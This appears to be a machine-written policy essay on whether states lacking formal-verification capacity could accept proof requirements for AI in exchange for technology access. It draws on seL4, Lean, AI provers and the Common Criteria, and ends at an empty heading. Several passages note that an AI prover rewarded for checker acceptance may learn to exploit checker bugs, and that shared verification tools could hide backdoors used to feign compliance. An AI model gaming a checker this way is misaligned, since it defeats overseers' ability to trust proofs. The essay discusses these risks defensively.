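# Technology-access bargains for states that cannot produce formal safety proofs

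## What a proof requirement would ask of a state

A proof requirement would allow a developer to deploy an AI system only with a machine-checkable mathematical proof that the system meets a safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The idea comes from researchers who doubt that testing can give enough confidence in very capable systems. If an international agreement adopted it, the few countries and companies able to produce such proofs would have an advantage over everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a similar divide by recognising five nuclear-weapon states and binding its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. States that object to such a divide are usually offered a technology-access bargain, in which they accept the limits in return for technology, money or training. Whether such a bargain could work for proofs depends on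 what a state would need to be able to do for itself, which includes several different tasks, some of which need few resources.

### Formal verification and guaranteed safe AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking every step, that a system meets a stated specification. Testing, which means running a system on many inputs and looking for failures, can always miss one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which had months of evaluation before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects them. The prover is whoever or whatever found the proof, whether a person, a program or an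 AI system, and its identity does not affect the checker's result.

Take a water tank that holds 100 units. At the start of each step, a controller reads the level and shuts the inlet valve if the level is 97 or more. The engineers assume that at most 3 units flow in during a step while the valve is open. Their specification is that the level never exceeds 100, and they prove it by induction. Suppose the level x is at most 100 at the start of some step.

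- If x ≥ 97, the valve is shut, nothing enters, and the level stays at or below 100.
- If x < 97, the level after the step is at most x + 3, which is less than 100.

So a tank that is not overfull at the start never overflows.

Now suppose the real inflow is 5. The tank stands at 96 with the valve open, and one step later the level reaches 101 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the tank never overflows *if* inflow never exceeds 3. Shutting the valve at 95 would have prevented the spill, but only someone who had measured the pipe would know to ask for that. A state that has only a proof checker would see the proof accepted whether the real inflow was 3 or 5, so it could not detect the fault. It could read the figure 3 among the assumptions, which is easy with one pipe but much harder when the assumptions describe a power grid or how millions of people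 respond to a chatbot.

The tank example has all three parts of what Skalse and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. The rule about 100 units is the specification. The claim about inflow is part of the world model, the formal description of the system's surroundings that the proof relies on. The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Its output can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a definite yes.

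Skalse and colleagues set demanding requirements for the other two parts, the specification and the world model. The specification should encode a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data, and level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 means causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 means models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. For a system that deals with human users or the world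 economy, Skalse and colleagues think building the model by hand may not be enough, and AI would have to generate much of it.

### Chips that refuse unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, turned this kind of engineering into a plan for controlling AI. They start from proof-carrying code, which they trace to a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy stated conditions, and the recipient can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the technique from narrow properties of programs to safety in general, and to build the check into hardware. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. The processors that run AI would run only code with a valid proof, and the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make them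 that way.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the proof requirement with drug approval, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells anything. Their version automates the enforcement. A drug regulator can grant an exemption, and a government can leave a treaty, but a chip designed to block unproved code will keep blocking it, whether or not the importing country's parliament ever voted for the rule. They have "society" agree on the standards, which raises the question of which society would decide under a worldwide mandate.

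Human teams have verified whole operating-system kernels, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan effort. But even they find the inner workings of large neural networks too messy for easy verification. They expect that AI would first have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, a view they call controversial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated provably safe AI as of "medium" feasibility and 3 to 15 years away. That estimate dates from November 2024, and automated proving has been advancing quickly, so the lower end deserves some weight.

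The best recent evidence comes from ARIA, a British public funding agency that runs a research programme on such proofs. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, revised in May 2026, Ammann reports that frontier AI advanced faster than expected and that the agency moved £18 million from training models into verification tools. ARIA (2025) had already described widening the tools' scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In a funding call open until July 2026, ARIA asked applicants to identify the most ambitious security-critical systems that can be verified today, which suggests the funders regard the limits of verification as unsettled even for software. A proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe in the open world is much further off.

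No treaty in force appears to require a proof, though the evidence is indirect. Ammann's programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it. She now writes that timely international agreement on this has become "less likely", which is a judgement about prospects and doesn't rule out a clause in some draft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a shortage of rules on AI of any kind, and of ways to verify compliance with them. Scher and Thiergart would like to discuss agreements that rest on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They fall back on limits to computing power because AI safety is too poorly understood to specify such a case for a treaty, so experts are unlikely to be able to specify a proof soon.

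### Five tasks, and which of them a state can borrow

A state's verification capacity is the people, tools and computing power it needs to meet a proof requirement by itself. The work involves five tasks, which differ greatly in whether a government can use another party's result without trusting that party.

**Writing the specification** takes people who know what harm they want to prevent and logicians who can express that in a formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro keep this step in human hands, with AI assistance. Copying a foreign specification is easy, but a state cannot check it against any independent fact, because it records choices. A specification for a grid controller might cap the yearly risk of a national blackout, and a controller could satisfy it by cutting off the same poor province every time demand peaks. Ammann lists as an open problem how affected groups should deliberate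 over acceptable risk and how to combine their preferences. Some harms also cannot be stated formally. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips that enforce agreed rules, point out that misuse often lies in what someone does with the result of a computation, which the chip cannot observe. A state can safely adopt another's specification only if it has people able to read it critically and the standing to get it changed.

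**Validating the world model** takes engineers, scientists and local measurements. Borrowing works worst for this task, because an accurate model of one country's grid is wrong for its neighbour's, and a proof checker would not detect the mismatch. Critics of the whole research programme focus on this step. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that accurate data on starting conditions would be very hard to get even if they did. One of the programme's supporters, in a reply posted under Dickson's essay, grants most of the specific points but expects AI to become far more mathematically capable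 over the next decade, and adversaries far more dangerous. He may be right about the mathematics, but more mathematics would not measure the inflow to the tank, and a state without its own engineers and instruments would have to rely on someone else for that number.

**Producing the proof** has traditionally needed the rarest skill of the five tasks, but it is also the one a state can most safely leave to others. Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search through candidates whose number grows exponentially with proof length, while recognising a valid proof is easy. The prover can be a rival government or an untrusted AI system, because the checker rejects the proof if it is wrong.

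**Checking the proof** takes comparatively few resources. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A handful of competent programmers could read such a program line by line, or write their own and compare the results. That would give a small state about as much independence as it will get in this field. The state would still have to accept the axioms, and checking may require more computing power in the future, since Ammann expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's.

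**Confirming that the deployed system is the one proved** requires hardware security and inspectors, because a proof about one version of a system may not hold for the next. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the code and the model's trained parameters match those the evaluators saw. They warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government.

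That raises the question of who made the chip. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices. If testers sample a fraction p, the chance that at least one of n compromised chips lands in the sample is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sampling one chip in a thousand would catch a bad batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. An attacker targeting one small country might need only 100 compromised chips, which the same sampling would catch less than 10% of the time. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign chips to buyers at random, so that nobody can steer a bad batch to a chosen country. For states that belong to no major bloc, they suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if the outputs disagree. Those states could then trust the device as long as they trust the blocs not to collude.

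Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them. If so, finding proofs, which looks like the great advantage today, is the skill most likely to become widely available of all these tasks. A bargain that provided only proving software would then be sharing a capability that was already losing value.

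### Exclusion and dependence

The objection that a proof requirement would divide the world does not seem to have a standard published statement, at least not one specifically about proofs, so it has to be assembled from two related arguments. The first is the old complaint about the nuclear order that rules against a dangerous technology can lock in an existing hierarchy. The second is that states without their own assessors have to rely on others for AI assurance, which means assessing and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, by any method from testing to proof.

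Scher and Thiergart come close to this objection in their work on verifying AI agreements, but they don't make it. They note that concentrating AI chips, for instance through export controls, makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to take part. They leave benefit sharing out of scope and suggest reading their work as a study of how the United States and China could check on each other. Any other country would have less reason to see the involvement of fewer governments as an advantage.

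The first form of the objection is *exclusion*, meaning that a state's own firms cannot deploy what they build because they cannot produce the proof. With Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, this would apply even to a system meant only for domestic use. Aarne and Petrie note that states able to make their own chips could gradually leave a hardware-enforced agreement by going back to unrestricted chips. States that import their chips do not have this option.

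Several things would limit this effect. The proposals target powerful systems, which no firm in most countries is currently building. Aarne and Petrie would let small clusters of chips run anything, and would make permission to run certain approved models irrevocable. The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also loose, since that treaty limits its privileged group to states that qualified by a fixed date, while any state that learned to produce proofs would be free to deploy. And if nobody can yet prove a frontier system safe, a requirement adopted tomorrow would exclude the United States and China too, and the divide between states would begin only when the first developer succeeded.

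*Dependence* is the form that is harder to remedy. The state gets the technology but must accept foreign proofs, along with the specifications and world models behind them. Its checker can catch a false proof, but not a valid proof that rests on the wrong specification or world model. Someone must also approve changes to the rules. In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, chips accept a new ruleset only if all the participants, or a large fraction of them, have cryptographically signed it. They think this could give a broader set of states some say over the technology. Whether it does depends on who holds a signing key and how many signatures are required, and a state with a key but no experts would be signing rules it could not evaluate.

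Defenders of a proof requirement can reply that states without verification capacity are also exposed to unproved systems, probably more than other states are. They already import AI they cannot assess. An AI-assisted cyberattack or a pathogen designed with AI would reach them no matter where the system ran. Without the requirement, they would depend on a foreign developer's assurance that its tests went well, and a proof would at least give them something their own programmers could check.

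This is a strong argument against scrapping the requirement, but it does much less to justify the terms. A country can benefit from a requirement that binds everyone and still have good reason to refuse a deal in which others write the specification, because it is protected only against the harms they thought to include. The reply also depends on the world model being sound. If it isn't, the importing state may be worse off than before, because an accepted proof gives officials a reason to stop monitoring the tank.

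## Who can produce and check proofs today: the seL4 kernel and the Lean proof assistant

The best evidence of how much work a large proof takes comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A team in Sydney finished proving seL4's code correct in July 2009, estimated how many person-years each part had taken, and published the proofs for anyone to rerun. The proof assistant Lean is a better example for checking, because its design lets outsiders repeat a check with software they wrote themselves.

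### What the Sydney team proved

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe the seL4 kernel at three levels in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. An abstract specification, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, states what each operation should do. A more detailed specification, which a tool translates from a working prototype, states how the kernel does it. The third level is the C code that runs. The team proved that the C code can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that this specification allows only what the abstract one allows, so if the abstract specification rules out a crash, the C code cannot crash.

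Logicians call this functional correctness. It means only that the code matches a document few people can read, so the team then proved properties that a user would recognise. These include integrity, which means that a program running on seL4 cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot obtain other programs' information. A separate tool compares the compiled program with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler on hardware the tool supports. The Sydney group, Trustworthy Systems, counts 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified, and 200,000 lines of proof.

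The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions for readers with no training in logic. The team left unverified about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proof assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices writing directly to memory work correctly. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The Foundation, a non-profit that now looks after the kernel, advises concerned readers to worry about these assumptions before the reliability of the proof assistant.

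Experience supports that advice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. This is the project's own account, but the code is public, and anyone who found such a defect would have good reason to announce it. People have found small defects in the parts that the proof assumes are correct, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The water tank also failed because of a wrong assumption, in its case the figure for the inflow. A state importing a verified kernel would therefore want engineers who can examine the proof's assumptions, and it could manage with fewer logicians.

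### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and that the correctness proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 went into proofs about seL4. The two specifications took only seven person-months. Later proofs about security, the compiled program and other features added roughly eight and a half person-years.

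The specifications took little effort partly because the designers already knew what a kernel should do. Nobody knows as clearly what counts as acceptable risk from a general-purpose AI system, so specifying it would probably take a much larger share of the effort.

The seL4 kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, or roughly $3 million for 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel built by the same methods to take eight person-years, or $127 a line. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the second-highest level of certification under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. That level requires weaker evidence than seL4's proof. Most governments could afford $3 million but would find it harder to recruit people who know both theorem proving and the system they are verifying.

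Scale is a separate problem. At $127 a line, ten million lines of software would cost $1.27 billion, and nobody knows whether the price per line would stay the same at that size.

Proofs also need upkeep, because the team must repair any proofs affected by a change to the kernel. A small optimisation that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* (Andronick 2019) gives a round figure of a million. Verified code also tends to be slower. The team's fastest unverified version passed a message between programs in 188 processor cycles, against 227 for the verified one. A state that wanted to verify its own AI systems would have to keep paying staff to maintain the proofs, so a grant for one proof would cover only the initial work.

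Rerunning the finished proof takes far less effort than producing it. According to the instructions for *L4.verified*, the repository that holds seL4's proofs, the check needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, and a single command reruns the proofs for one type of processor. A ministry could repeat the check on a good laptop if someone there could set up Isabelle.

### When the funder withdrew

The group did the original work at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government. CSIRO, the national science agency, absorbed NICTA in 2015 and disbanded the group in May 2021. In iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, a CSIRO spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere. The agency told staff that they would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. Less than two weeks earlier, it had announced $100 million for five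 growth areas, including AI. Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that the agency's chief executive later said the team did not fit the new focus on AI and that he doubted the research could become a viable company in Australia.

Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, protested in his blog post *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) that the agency was cutting its outstanding example of research excellence. Two years later, Tegmark and Omohundro used seL4 as their example of a verified operating system.

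Foreign buyers showed interest within days. Brookes reported in *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* that one was Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker thought to want the whole team and a laboratory in Australia. Another was A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, which would probably have moved the staff to Singapore. Instead, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) funded the group for six months. By then the group had only about a dozen people. Heiser said in iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* that it had lost more than half its people over the previous year, and with them some "really strong skills".

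seL4 fared better than the team that developed it. The developers had already placed it under the new seL4 Foundation, which CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* described in 2020 as independent and neutral. In 2021, UNSW announced a partnership with a research centre in the United Arab Emirates to extend seL4 to phones and drones, according to iTnews' *Australian developed secure microkernel takes to the skies*. Proofcraft, a company co-founded by two of the original researchers, has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, the seL4 Foundation reports.

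A state that had relied on the Sydney group would have kept the code and the proofs, but it would have had no say over whether anyone stayed to maintain them. Any bargain that promises access to another country's experts has this weakness. Australia changed its strategy without having any dispute with seL4's users, and maintenance depended on just a dozen people.

Users can buy some influence through the seL4 Foundation. According to its *Become a Member*, a guaranteed board seat costs 100,000 Swiss francs a year. Other members pay 2,500 to 35,000 francs and together elect one representative, while associates join free but have no vote. An earlier version of the terms put government entities in the free tier. The board decides how to spend the Foundation's money and sets trademark policy, but it can't stop anyone from copying the code, so lacking a vote is a much smaller problem for a state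 than lacking a licence would be. However, a state without a vote couldn't direct the Foundation's money towards verifying the hardware it uses.

### Where the experts are

No one seems to have published a count of formal-methods specialists by country, whether based on conference authorship, tool maintenance or membership of bodies such as the seL4 Foundation. The available evidence is partial. Isabelle came from Cambridge and Munich, Rocq (formerly Coq) from the French national institute Inria, and Lean from Microsoft's research arm in the United States. The seL4 Foundation's *Governing Board* lists the three founders, who all led the work in Sydney, along with one person from the American defence company Raytheon and one from the Chinese carmaker NIO. Two recent AI provers for seL4 came from Chinese universities, one of which worked with partners in Zurich and London.

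These examples are too few to rank countries, and a different selection could change the picture. They do suggest that expertise in formal proofs is distributed differently from strength in AI. Australia, France and Germany have people who can build and verify a system like seL4, though none of them leads in frontier AI. Under an agreement, such countries could provide training and assessment from outside the two leading AI powers.

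None of the institutions named here is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but that doesn't mean those regions lack talent. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, earned his doctorate in Rio de Janeiro and then built his best-known tools at Microsoft in the United States. If a programme trained specialists without giving them jobs at home, they might leave to work in foreign laboratories.

### How Lean checks a proof

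De Moura began Lean in 2013. It is free software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including for profit. Since 2023 a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed it on a five-year plan, mainly with money from American philanthropists. Volunteers, many of them academic mathematicians, maintain its main library, Mathlib. By 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro counted more than 100,000 theorems that people had proved in Lean. Under the licence, no government needs permission to use any of this, and a state could carry on with its own copy if the donors stopped funding Lean, though it would then have to pay its own maintainers.

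Lean's developers call its proof checker the kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel. In Lean, a proof is an object built from earlier facts, and the checker works out which statement it proves from how it was built. In the water tank example, suppose Lean has already accepted a fact T, that for every level x, if x < 97 then x + 3 < 100. To prove that a tank at 96 will still be below 100 after one step, which is the statement 96 + 3 < 100, someone submits T together with the number 96 and a proof E that 96 < 97. The checker then does the following.

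1. It looks up T and confirms that T is an accepted fact.
2. It puts 96 in place of x, which gives "if 96 < 97 then 96 + 3 < 100".
3. It works out what E proves and confirms that this is 96 < 97.
4. It concludes that 96 + 3 < 100 and compares this with the statement that the person set out to prove.

If E had proved 96 < 98 instead, the checker would have stopped at the third step, even though the claim is true. A proof of a serious theorem may need millions of such steps, but they all follow a short list of rules. The software that helps people find proofs is far larger than the checker, but nobody has to trust it.

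The checker is still a program, and Lean's has had bugs that would have let it accept a proof of something false. The developers fixed those bugs, and independent checkers guard against others. Lean can export a proof in a plain format that other programs can read, and programmers have written separate checkers for it, including nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself. Isabelle's proofs can also go through a separate small checker. If two checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, and their bugs were unrelated, both would accept it one time in a million.

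In practice the odds are worse than that, since programmers working from the same description tend to make the same mistakes. An AI prover could make them worse still, because if its developers reward it whenever the checker accepts its output, they reward finding a bug in the checker as much as finding a proof. The sensible precaution for a proof requirement would be to use several checkers written by teams in different countries.

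Proof assistants can also accept a file that lacks a full proof. Both Lean and Isabelle let an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful during drafting but isn't evidence that the theorem holds. Lean also has a shortcut that settles a question by running compiled code, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the compiler as well. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and both shortcuts appear on that list. An inspector trained to read it would catch them in minutes.

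### What AI provers have changed

Most AI provers are scored on mathematics problems. Two studies from early 2026 instead used seL4's own theorems, which are much closer to what a proof requirement would demand. The researchers took a theorem that the seL4 team had proved by hand, hid the proof and asked the prover for a new one. The prover succeeded if Isabelle accepted the new proof.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a prover that an organisation could run on its own computers. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. They made about 200,000 training examples from seL4's existing proofs. Each example pairs one proof step with an explanation of what the step does. The trained model takes a theorem, with the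 relevant definitions and earlier results, and writes the whole proof in one go. They have released it for anyone to use.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models of similar size but adds a search over proof steps. The model suggests several next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system applies rules to try to repair it, for instance by swapping in a similar result from the library. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any partial proof for which they find one. The search continues from the remaining partial proof that the model rates most likely to succeed. If the search stalls, the system runs Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover, as a last attempt.

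| Prover | Theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed), in an earlier study called Selene | 340 from seL4 | 27.06% |
| Small open-weight models, in an earlier study called FVEL | 1,077 from seL4 | 88 theorems, about 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B open-weight model | 660 from seL4 | 51.67% |
| Zhang and colleagues, same model | 451 from three other security projects | 53.88% |
| He and colleagues, small model with search | FVEL's seL4 benchmark | up to 77.6% |

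The two 2026 systems were evaluated on different test sets, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which is better. The earlier sets also contained many easy theorems. Nearly 40% of those in Selene need only a one-line proof, according to He and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training examples, but seL4's proofs have been public for years, so the model they started from may already have been trained on some of them.

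He and colleagues also asked two closed models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to prove a typical seL4 theorem, that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling references, swapping the contents of two slots that hold access rights will not create any. The human proof takes three steps. Both models recognised the setting and chose some of the right methods, but they misused a tactic specific to seL4 and cited results that don't exist. Further attempts using Isabelle's error messages also failed. The test covered only one theorem, and newer models have since replaced both. No head-to-head test of current closed models against small specialised ones on verification work seems to be available. Training on one project's proofs was enough to make a small, downloadable model useful on that project, which is encouraging for a state choosing what to ask for.

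He and colleagues report that their system reduced the proof work that experts had to write themselves by 71.1%. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take eight person-years, six of them for its proof. If the saving applied to all six, the proof would take less than two person-years and the whole verified kernel about four, which is what a standard effort-estimation tool estimates for writing seL4 without a proof.

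The real saving would probably be smaller. In these benchmarks, the prover starts with a correct statement and a library of results that lead up to it, whereas in a new project somebody has to work out what to prove. Much of that work is finding invariants, properties that stay true through every operation, such as "the level is at most 100" for the tank. In the larger of seL4's two correctness proofs, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants. That figure covers both proving invariants, which AI can now partly do, and discovering them, which neither study measured.

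### Public proofs from a private model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model that wrote them is not available to the public. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

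Anyone with a computer and a copy of Lean can check the formal proofs. They also have to read the formal statements, because a proof can pass Lean's check even if its theorem is weaker than the one stated in the manuscript. Manuscripts without a formal proof need ordinary refereeing, and 722 manuscripts would require many referees.

Outsiders cannot ask the model for a proof of their own. OpenAI chose the problems, so a government that wanted to verify the controller of its power grid would gain nothing from the release unless one of the 722 happened to help. Under a proof requirement, the company could keep publishing correct proofs about its own systems while every other developer waited for a comparable prover. The exclusion objection would then apply even though every proof was public and every checker was free.

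Small open-weight provers reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues' model fails to prove nearly half of its seL4 theorems, and for those a state would still need human experts or access to a stronger prover.

### What sharing would risk

The states and companies with the strongest provers would have reasons not to share them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of cooperation into four kinds: it might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. The paper compares four areas of research and finds cooperation less challenging on shared protocols and what it calls verification mechanisms than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, though it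 doesn't advise against trying the harder two.

They use "verification" to mean any technical way of confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, including inspections of data centres. This includes formal verification, but they call today's methods "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models or for complex agents that deal with people. So their favourable verdict concerns research that rivals might do together, not handing over a powerful prover. That would fall more naturally under their heading of infrastructure, where they worry that general-purpose tools could serve other ends.

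They give two reasons for thinking verification relatively safe. First, much of it only confirms what the developer already knew, so it doesn't teach anyone how to build a better system. Second, the parties can agree in advance on what the tools may reveal, as the Open Skies Treaty did when it limited surveillance flights to certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But they make an exception for some formal methods, which could uncover properties of a system that its developers had missed.

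That exception matters for security because when an attempt to prove a program secure fails, the point where it fails may be a bug. The seL4 team found and repaired a few defects this way in a hand-optimised part of the kernel that handles messages. An attacker with a strong prover could look for such defects in somebody else's code and exploit them. Proofs that the checker accepts can also be used to train the prover's next version, a possibility that He and colleagues mention for their own system. The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts is presumably good at many things besides mathematics, and whoever received a copy would get those abilities too.

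These worries barely apply to the proof checkers, which are already public and contain no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do so because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A proof checker is similar. Sharing a small model trained on seL4's proofs is also a modest step, and its makers have already given it away.

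The receiving state has its own reason to be careful, because shared tools may carry backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a flaw in jointly developed verification tools and later use it to feign compliance. A backdoored prover could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could still spy on its users or damage their computers. A backdoored checker could accept a false proof, though a second checker written by an unrelated team would probably expose the error.

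A backdoor in a library of definitions would be the worst of these. If a shared library defined "secure" so loosely that an insecure system qualified, the proofs built on it would still be valid, and every independent checker would accept them because all the checkers use the same definition. Only a person who read and understood the definition would notice. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying large bounties to people who find flaws. This is probably the best protection available to a state with few experts of its own, as long as some of the people collecting the bounties come from countries the backdoor would harm.

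A company could also keep its prover and sell access to it. A state would send in a statement and get back a proof, which it could check. The company would not have to give away the model, but it would see the specification and design of every system the state wanted to verify, which for a power grid or a defence network is close to a list of targets. The company could also end the service whenever its strategy changed.

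## The Common Criteria arrangement: states that issue security certificates and states that accept them

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, an agency in one country certifies an IT product, such as a firewall or a passport chip, and the other member countries accept the certificate. Some members issue certificates and the rest only accept them. A proof requirement might divide states in roughly the same way. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the arrangement lets any member apply to become an issuer, and two issuers have given up that role by choice.

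### What a certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A vendor writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects and against which threats. The vendor then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against that document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an average cost of $250,000 and a usual wait of six months to a year.

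Because the vendor writes the security target, two certificates for the same kind of product can cover different things. One database may be certified for its access controls and another for how it protects stored data. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier stress in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* that the level on a certificate indicates only how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product, not whether the software is secure. A buyer who doesn't read the security target may rely on a certificate that doesn't cover the protection they need, just as a state may accept a valid proof of the wrong specification.

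Protection profiles reduce this problem. A profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, so a vendor who adopts it can't leave out the inconvenient requirements. But when Kaluvuri and colleagues analysed nearly 1,900 certificates, only about 14% of the products in an average category conformed to any profile. They suggest that a profile written for one group of buyers gives a vendor little advantage in the general market. The figure is old, and profiles have become more important since.

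The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, and Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) sets out how far members recognise them. Other members treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2, unless the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, in which case they can recognise the certificate up to level 4. An international technical community writes these profiles with the endorsement of the arrangement's management committee.

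| Level | Official description | Recognition by other members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Full |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Full |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | As level 2, or full under a collaborative profile |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | As level 2, or full under a collaborative profile |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | As level 2, or at most level 4 under a collaborative profile |
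| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Same as level 5 |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Same as level 5 |

A plus sign after the number means the product also met some requirements outside the level's standard package. At level 7, the developer has to describe the product's security policy and high-level design in formal language and prove that the two agree. The developer doesn't have to produce proofs about the code itself, such as those the seL4 team produced.

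### The members

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 members by September 2026. Eighteen issue certificates: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other 18 only accept them: Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The total may have risen since, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026) announced a ceremony for new members in Rome on 29 September but did not name them.

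The division doesn't follow wealth or technical skill very closely. Denmark, Israel and the United Kingdom could all run laboratories if they wanted to, and India and Malaysia do run them. Poorer regions are mostly outside the arrangement. Ethiopia is the only African member and Latin America has no members, so Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are absent.

China and Russia are also outside the arrangement, but Sun and colleagues note that China certifies products under its own adapted version of the Common Criteria and that Russia's national scheme also draws on the standard. Member countries don't recognize either government's certificates. Chinese and Russian companies can still get recognized certificates, because issuing states will evaluate foreign products. Spain and the Netherlands have both certified databases made by the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2021 Spain certified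 a firewall from the Russian company Positive Technologies.

This matters for the exclusion objection because a proof requirement would do less harm to firms in states without verification capacity if any recognised assessor could take their cases, whatever their own government had signed. The firms would still need to find a proof and pay for the assessment, but their government's lack of experts wouldn't keep them off the market.

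### Becoming an issuer

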